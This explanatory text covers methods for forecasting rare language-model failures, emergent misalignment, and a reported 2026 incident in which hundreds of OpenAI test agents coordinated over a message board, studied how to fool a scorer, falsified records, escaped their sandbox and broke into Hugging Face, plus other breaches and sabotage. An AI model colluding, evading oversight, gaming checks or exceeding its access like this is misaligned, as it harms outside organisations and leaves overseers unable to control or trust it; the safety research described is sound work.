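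In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They measured how likely each prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. For comparison with fitting a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, they fitted a log-normal curve to all of them.

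The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

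An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The log-normal curve does worse because ordinary queries, which make up most of the test, determine its shape. It also underestimated the worst query's risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error for the worst query from 2.0 to 1.3, but reduced the curve's only from 2.4 to 2.3.

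Although the average error was a factor of 50, Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecast errors thus also have a long tail, and a developer cannot tell beforehand whether a forecast is close to the truth or far off.

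The longest extrapolation in these experiments was by a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to the billions that models receive would take a factor of at least a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend smoothly to that scale, because it only requires extending the same line a little further, but a test to confirm this would be too expensive for anyone to run. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas in practice attackers change their queries when the first attempts fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model after its release.

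### Measuring a very small probability

The second step of the method takes the most compute. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same harmful information in many wordings. When they sampled whole answers instead, they could draw only 100 to 500 per query. If a query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, about 95% of 500-answer samples would contain no harmful answer.

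In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much such small samples miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training, to five models trained to refuse them. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

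| Model | One answer (the likeliest token each time) | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A number ending in B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The 8B Llama model and the Qwen model look equally safe after one answer, but after 10,000 answers the Llama model has failed on about 30 more requests.

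Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. But even if every Olmo failure were a false alarm, its 17.9% failure rate would imply only about one false alarm in 50,000 answers. The judge could be less reliable on other models' answers, but a gap as wide as 18% to 74% is probably mostly real.

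Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is too slow for routine use, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling here too, this time over answers. They draw answers from a second model, a variant of the first that gives harmful answers much more often, and correct for the difference. Let c be the query and x an answer. Let p(x|c) be the probability of that answer under the model being tested and q(x|c) its probability under the second model, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x|c) × h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x|c) leaves the sum unchanged:

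Σ p(x|c) × h(x) = Σ q(x|c) × [p(x|c)/q(x|c)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the second model, with each harmful answer weighted by p/q. The estimate from k sampled answers is therefore the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by k.

Suppose a model gives one harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and a second model gives it with probability 1 in 5. Out of 500 answers from the second model, about 100 will be harmful. Each of these is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct value. Sampling 500 answers from the first model would usually give an estimate of zero.

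The method can fail if the two models tend to be harmful in different ways. Suppose the first model also gives another harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, but the second model gives it with probability only 1 in 100,000. The true probability of a harmful answer from the first model is now 0.0002. In 500 samples, the second answer will almost never appear, so the estimate will usually be half the true value. When it does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.02, about 100 times the true value. Like the insurer's average loss, the estimate is right on average but nearly always too low. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a second model that stays close to the first.

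Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They could not check much smaller estimates, because 10,000 samples will usually contain no harmful answer if the probability is far below 1 in 10,000. For one request, they estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. That estimate depends entirely on the second model having found the right kinds of answer.

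The method requires access to a model's weights (its internal parameters), so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. A more capable model might produce harmful answers that the judge fails to detect. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, but they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations.

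### Small changes in wording

Accurate measurements of each request show that its elicitation probability depends heavily on its exact wording. Angell and colleagues used another model to produce 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the original wording had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, and the worst of the 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

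A tester who measures one wording of a request perfectly has therefore learned little about the request as a whole. Testers can instead measure many queries and forecast from the distribution of their elicitation probabilities. If a share F of test queries has an elicitation probability below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99% and n = 100, this is 63%.

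Angell and colleagues tested the formula by using a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%. It worked well, but the test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and nearly every rewording in it had others with the same meaning in the first.

### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined what happens when the new queries are less like the old ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), they divide the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast for the worst query into parts:

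forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G.

- **T is noise from the draw of the test set.** The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in about 1,000 exceeds, but that score varies from draw to draw. There is a 39% chance that it lies beyond the one-in-2,000 level and only a 14% chance that it falls short of the one-in-500 level. This makes the line climb too fast on average, so T tends to push the forecast up. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from the scale of the model's tail.
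- **C is the curvature of the tail.** In the table with the hypothetical queries, the exponent shrinks by a third per row. If it halved in each row after the test ended, the worst query in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 32, and the forecast of 1 in 460 would be much too low. If the tail bends the other way, the forecast is too high.
- **G is the effect of a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.** It can only make the forecast too low.

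Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the line fitted to the test would still put the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries at 1 in 460, but about ten of those queries would have a probability of 50%. The ordinary queries might lie exactly on the line, so a good fit would not rule out this error.

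Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real chatbot prompts labeled as toxic in the data set, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. With only 44 prompts in the test set, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true risk of the worst prompt was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters had the smallest error and the 27-billion-parameter version had the largest, but the error did not rise or fall steadily with model size in either the Gemma 3 or the Qwen3 family.

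These results seem to contradict Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low. But the tests differed in size, and 44 prompts are very few. Schwarzer and Niekum ran another experiment with one small model and toxic or otherwise flagged prompts. Their forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Their forecasts for two other measures, reply length and a toxicity rating, were too high in every test. They suspect that such measures have a ceiling and that the forecast line continues past it.

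Since the forecasts can be too high or too low, a developer can't correct them with a fixed safety margin. Multiplying every forecast by 246 would have covered the worst of these cases but would make many safe models look dangerous.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

A better forecasting formula cannot help if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals nothing about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line:

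1. Take a large set of inputs and split it at random into a small group, which plays the part of the test, and a large group, which plays the part of the deployment.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the small group and measure its squared errors on the highest scores in the large group.
3. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce these errors, as in ordinary training. Add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on normal tasks.
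4. Repeat with new random splits.

The model could learn to fit the line by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from 0.11 to above 0.5. The main version of the method therefore discards any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested it in two constructed settings. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In round numbers, a forecast that was typically off by a factor of more than 50 was now off by a factor of less than two. Training the model only to leak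 less often, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

In the second setting, a simulated agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to do the task better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better here only after an added correction to the forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

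In the first attempts on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved but the models collapsed. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence, because most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version, which limits how far each score may move, kept the replies normal for 79 of 80 ordinary prompts. It cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, which makes the typical error, in powers of ten, a little more than half as large.

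Training a model against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from versions of a larger model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. This is good evidence for the password game, but most harms are much harder to recognise than a leaked password.

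### Inputs that no test contains

These methods apply to failures that someone has already described and that inputs like those in the test can cause, even if only with a tiny probability. Such failures are grey swans. One example is a model complying with a request that it refuses 99,999 times out of 100,000. Another is a failure caused by an unlucky wording of a familiar request. Small tests used to miss both, but developers now have reasonable ways to estimate their risk, at least when they can run the model themselves.

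A forecast from a small test can't cover a kind of input that the test never sampled, just as a record of rain floods can't be used to estimate the wave from a collapsed dam. Schwarzer and Niekum show how little warning there may be. Suppose real use matches the test except for two queries in a million of a new and dangerous kind. Nearly any comparison of averages would find the test queries and the real ones practically identical, but a deployment of a million queries would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the new kind.

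Their training method has the same limit. When they built the password tests from only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment from the others, the untrained model's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, which means its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 5,000. Training removed most of this error, but only because it used examples of the stronger attacks, which someone had to know about first.

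In an extreme case, a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, so tests contain none of the inputs that make it dangerous. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could receive in use, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over that distribution. If nobody could find the input that triggers the behaviour, importance sampling would fail, but activation extrapolation might still work. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to calculate. They have tried activation extrapolation only on single tokens from models with at most four layers.

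Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real queries while a model is in use, so that the data include new kinds of input as people send them. This could work well for failures that do limited harm. But if two queries in a million are of a dangerous new kind, the first will arrive after about 500,000 queries on average. When a single failure is unacceptable, that may be too late, because the first such query may itself cause the failure.

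## Whether recent surprises from AI systems were black swans

In early 2025, researchers reported a failure in language models that apparently nobody had thought to test for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. People had worried for years that agents might escape from tests, but this escape went much further than even specialists had expected.

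### A model trained on insecure code

Fine-tuning is a small amount of extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, the paper's last author, described the experiment on Filan's AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

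When the team asked the model which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. At other times it chose Gandhi and Martin Luther King, as the original model would have. To find the cause, the team also trained the model on other data. The table gives the results Evans described to Filan, except for the row on code that users requested, which he described to Qureshi in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

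| Extra training | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| None | Practically none in thousands of samples |
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 6% on questions chosen in advance, 20% on eight selected ones |
| Secure code for nearly the same requests | 1–2% at most |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, e.g. for a security class | Mostly none |
| Complying with harmful requests | Very few |

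The deception seems to matter more than the code. The 6% is the fairer figure, because the team selected the eight questions after seeing where the bad answers mostly occurred.

A 6% rate is too high to count as a tail event, since anyone who trained such a model and sampled 50 answers to those questions would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Evans's team found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behavior. The model trained on insecure code output a low score for its own alignment, and Betley wondered whether the score was accurate.

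Before publishing, the team surveyed AI and safety researchers, who did not predict the result. Evans calls it "a little survey", so it can't show how many experts would have been surprised. But it recorded people's expectations before they knew the result, so hindsight could not bias their answers. After most disasters, researchers have only people's memories of what they expected.

Explanations followed quickly. Evans suggests that training makes malicious code more likely partly by making the assistant's whole character more malicious. The model may learn to be a generally bad assistant more easily than one that is bad only when writing Python, because internet text contains few characters of the second kind. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict how aligned its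 answers would be afterwards. Some of the information needed to predict the result was therefore available beforehand, but nobody had a reason to look for it.

Part of the measured effect may be less surprising than it looks. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an online critique, gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice that offers more of it when asked, "What is your wish?" The question is vague, and the model answers it with the kind of advice it was trained to give. This can't explain why a model trained on insecure code would choose Nazis as dinner guests, since they have nothing to do with insecure code.

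Evans knows of no theory or argument that predicted the result, although researchers had long discussed the broader possibility that training could give a model goals its developers didn't intend. The survey suggests that experts considered the specific effect unlikely. Evans thinks the original GPT-4 might already have shown it, so OpenAI could perhaps have found it years earlier.

The experiment did no damage, so it lacks the extreme impact that a black swan requires. In Barth and Schreft's scheme it would be a duck. Later work shows how the problem could become more serious. Evans told Qureshi about an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during realistic training and then misbehaved more widely. When the researchers let it work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Developers learned from these experiments, with little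 harm done, that they need to test for this behavior.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 did cause damage. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on them, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) with help from Redwood Research. The investigation examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

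OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Events then unfolded as follows:

1. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.
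2. On 8 July, one of them noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, and left a message there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages.
3. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from using it because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way.
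4. They formed teams to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to gain information for the others.
5. Agents had reached the internet through flaws in the package store. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials online, and the next day agents used further flaws to get into the company's servers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined in.
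6. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. This explanation was simple and plausible, but about a month later Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, since they could already calculate the answers. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

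The revised explanation also has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some records of their own actions, apparently as small tests.

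### What people had foreseen

OpenAI had built closed test environments partly to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside, so its engineers had clearly considered that agents might make them. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model, a public account of how the company tested it, had also described a small precedent in September 2024. When a hacking task failed to start, the model used a misconfigured service on the host machine to get the answer.

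The strongest evidence that the break-in was foreseeable comes from OpenAI's own records in the two months before it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in the package store |
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet through the store; around then, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the store |
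| 27 June | After an alert, staff link the activity to ExploitGym and a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down the store, and responders find the compromise |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |

The alert of 27 June was almost a usable warning. Two weeks before the break-in, staff understood what the agents were doing, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how important the message board was.

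The scale and coordination of the attack, however, surprised Cotra, who studies AI risk professionally and already knew that an attack had taken place. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched several helpers. She had not expected large-scale messaging, agents making sacrifices for one another, or efforts to falsify transcripts, and she had guessed wrong about the motive. According to Cotra, the typical publicly known case six months earlier involved a single agent that edited the tests it had to pass or opened an answer file.

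Whether people foresaw an event therefore depends on how precisely one describes it. "An agent leaves its test environment" was a familiar idea, while "700 agents attack another company to study a check that doesn't exist" was not. The useful level of detail is the one that would have changed a decision. OpenAI needed only the general idea to justify cutting its agents off from a shared package store. With emergent misalignment, the general worry that training can go wrong would not have led anyone to ask a coding model whom it would invite to dinner.

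### Why the agents failed together

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. That description resembles one of Paté-Cornell's perfect storms, except that these factors were not independent. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board, where it met other agents with the same problem.

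OpenAI found cases in which a model had earned a reward during training after using tools or access that it wasn't supposed to have. The research model behind most of the attack had also been in training while the earlier message board existed, so the notes from May may have made the events in July more likely.

Copies of a model can fail together because they share a flaw, even if they never communicate. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of that one research model. The agent that started the main message board didn't know others had set up another about five hours earlier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood each other's very short messages remarkably well, perhaps because they were copies working on similar tasks.

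Communication between AI agents makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way out of its test environment. If the agents are isolated and their discoveries are independent, one gets out on average, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 9 million. If every agent shares what it discovers, there is a 63% chance that all 10,000 can get out.

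Something similar happened on the message board, where about 20% of the agents were involved with Hugging Face before one of them confirmed a way to read files on its servers. The share then rose above 90%. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Testing that model alone in a clean environment would not have revealed this danger.

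### Records from weaker models

Each new model weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If an older model completed 3,000 tests without escaping, the rule of three would put its escape rate below 0.1%. That bound would not apply to a new model that can find flaws the old one couldn't, or that works on each task for days instead of minutes.

OpenAI's records show that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common even within a single training run, over the part the company examined. If the rate of such attempts doubled every four months, the same number of tests would produce eight times as many attempts as the year before.

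Emergent misalignment was also stronger in more capable models. Evans told Filan that misaligned answers to the eight selected questions rose from 20% in GPT-4o to perhaps 60% in the newer GPT-4.1. Weaker models showed much less of the effect after training on the same code. He thinks this is because a model has to understand why it is wrong to hide a security hole from a novice before it can learn anything general from doing so. If he is right, developers who tested only weak models could have concluded that the training was fairly safe.

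### An ordinary security failure?

Many people see the July incident as a failure of basic security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on a machine with no connection to anything else.

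Better engineering would probably have prevented the break-in, and calling it a black swan would be the kind of excuse that Paté-Cornell complains about. Many of OpenAI's research tasks used the same login for the package store, and the company restarted the tests two days after finding the store compromised. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

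Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The probabilities of the two causes multiply. Suppose one test environment in 100 has a gap that would let a program out. If the program exploits such a gap once in 10,000 runs, the chance of an escape in any one run is one in a million. If the program is an agent that finds and uses the gap half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 200 with no change in security. Such gaps are common in large organisations, and most do little harm because no program inside is searching for them. OpenAI therefore had good reason to change both its networks and its training.

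### Other incidents, and who could have known

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

An event that has happened before can still be a black swan to people who don't know about the earlier cases. The breaches at Anthropic began before the attack on Hugging Face but became public more than two weeks after it, so the public could not have taken them as a warning. A known type of event can also take a form that the people exposed to it had little reason to expect, as the avalanche at Montroc did.

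For OpenAI, the break-in was a grey swan. Its engineers had planned for agents trying to get out, its staff had seen them do it, and the decision to resume testing on 7 July implies that those in charge thought the remaining risk was small. The coordination of hundreds of agents was much closer to a black swan, even for a specialist like Cotra. Like any company that holds other people's data, Hugging Face had to expect intruders, but it had far less reason to expect them to come from another company's safety test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July.

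What developers disclose about this incident will partly determine whether the next one surprises people. METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

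## Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe

The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and no AI system has yet caused anything close to a global disaster, so people who estimate the chance of one have no earlier cases to count. Many call their estimate "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to human extinction. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how the term went mainstream in September 2026, after some current and former Anthropic employees said they believed AI could wipe out the human race.

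### Guessing without a precedent

Some forecasters start from a reference class, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. The estimate depends largely on which class they choose. It will start near zero if the class is new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, and much higher if the class is species that met a more intelligent competitor.

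Some forecasters split the catastrophe into steps, guess a probability for each and multiply them. Suppose a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe only if it seeks control and people then fail to stop it, and a forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 50% or 2%. If the two probabilities are independent, the four equally likely combinations give risks of 25%, 1%, 1% and 0.04%. The average is 6.8%, although three of the four risks are 1% or less. If both probabilities depend on the same unknown fact, so that both are 50% or both are 2%, the average rises to 12.5%.

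In his essay contest entry *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates analysed this kind of uncertainty and reached a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argues that averages mislead when the guesses span several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But a government that bases decisions on expected losses still needs the average, because the unlikely bad case contributes most of the expected loss.

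Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also requires defining each step. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed, and complains that warnings about AI leave these terms vague. If an AI system helps someone build a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and biologists are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether it could kill everyone. He has a point about expertise, but he also suggests that AI might only bring forward a virus that someone would have built later anyway. Even then, a few years' delay could matter a great deal if vaccines improved in the meantime.

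### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow the range of estimates by having people debate them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

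Participants cannot be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction by 2100, so for questions like this the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages accurate forecasts if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

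| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', and the two groups did not converge even after the four months of discussion that Karger and colleagues describe. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that the groups were supposed to combine their strengths and agree on good predictions.

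The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and people who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. They looked for questions whose answers would change their minds within a few years, and expected one of the best they found to close the gap by about one point. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

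### Checking the short-range forecasts

The tournament also asked about the near future, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. Neither group beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended existing trends, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

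Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
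| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of perhaps two to four. If the outcomes were independent, the factor would be about 65, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups' forecasts would give to all four happening. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so together they are little more evidence than one of them alone.

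The experts may also expect more of technology than the superforecasters do. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. These were not the experts who forecast AI, but their errors are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of deeper insight.

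Forecasters who correctly predict the speed of AI progress may also still be wrong about the danger. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by putting the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at 50% and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 0.76%. If the recent results convinced him that powerful AI was certain to arrive, his estimate would only double to 0.76%, a quarter of the experts' median. Nearly all of the disagreement would be about what powerful AI does, which can't be settled by results from mathematics contests.

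Across all participants, the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks. So far, therefore, short-run accuracy gives no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Newer surveys

Most of the surveys since then have asked experts questions that will have clear answers sooner. The institute now runs a standing panel that forecasts AI progress in monthly surveys. Its working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) also surveyed 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, and 38 forecasters with strong records, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts. That is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in imminent disaster,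 but the survey was about growth and jobs, so it doesn't imply a low estimate of the chance of extinction.

In September 2026, when P(doom) was in the news, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of finance experts whether AI investment puts the economy at risk. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) shows that the panel disagreed about chip suppliers lending to their own customers. Two panelists addressed this lending but not P(doom). Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks the feedback it creates makes the system more fragile, while Jonathan Parker of MIT thinks it keeps losses within the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

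Ordinary voters gave far more alarming answers than the experts in the 2022 tournament. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of voters both named it and thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name it. People who believed that AI would probably kill everyone would presumably care more about it than about taxes, so the 27% is better evidence of unease than of a considered probability.

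Financial markets don't provide a better estimate. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) describes investors as untroubled, but an investor who feared extinction would gain little by selling shares, since the money would be worthless if the fear came true. Share prices could therefore look normal at almost any P(doom).

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, they argue, and all of them fail here:

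- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier accidents among similar drivers. Nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough for that.
- **A theory.** Astronomers have watched thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.
- **A track record.** People might trust a forecaster who has often been right, but skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land next year.

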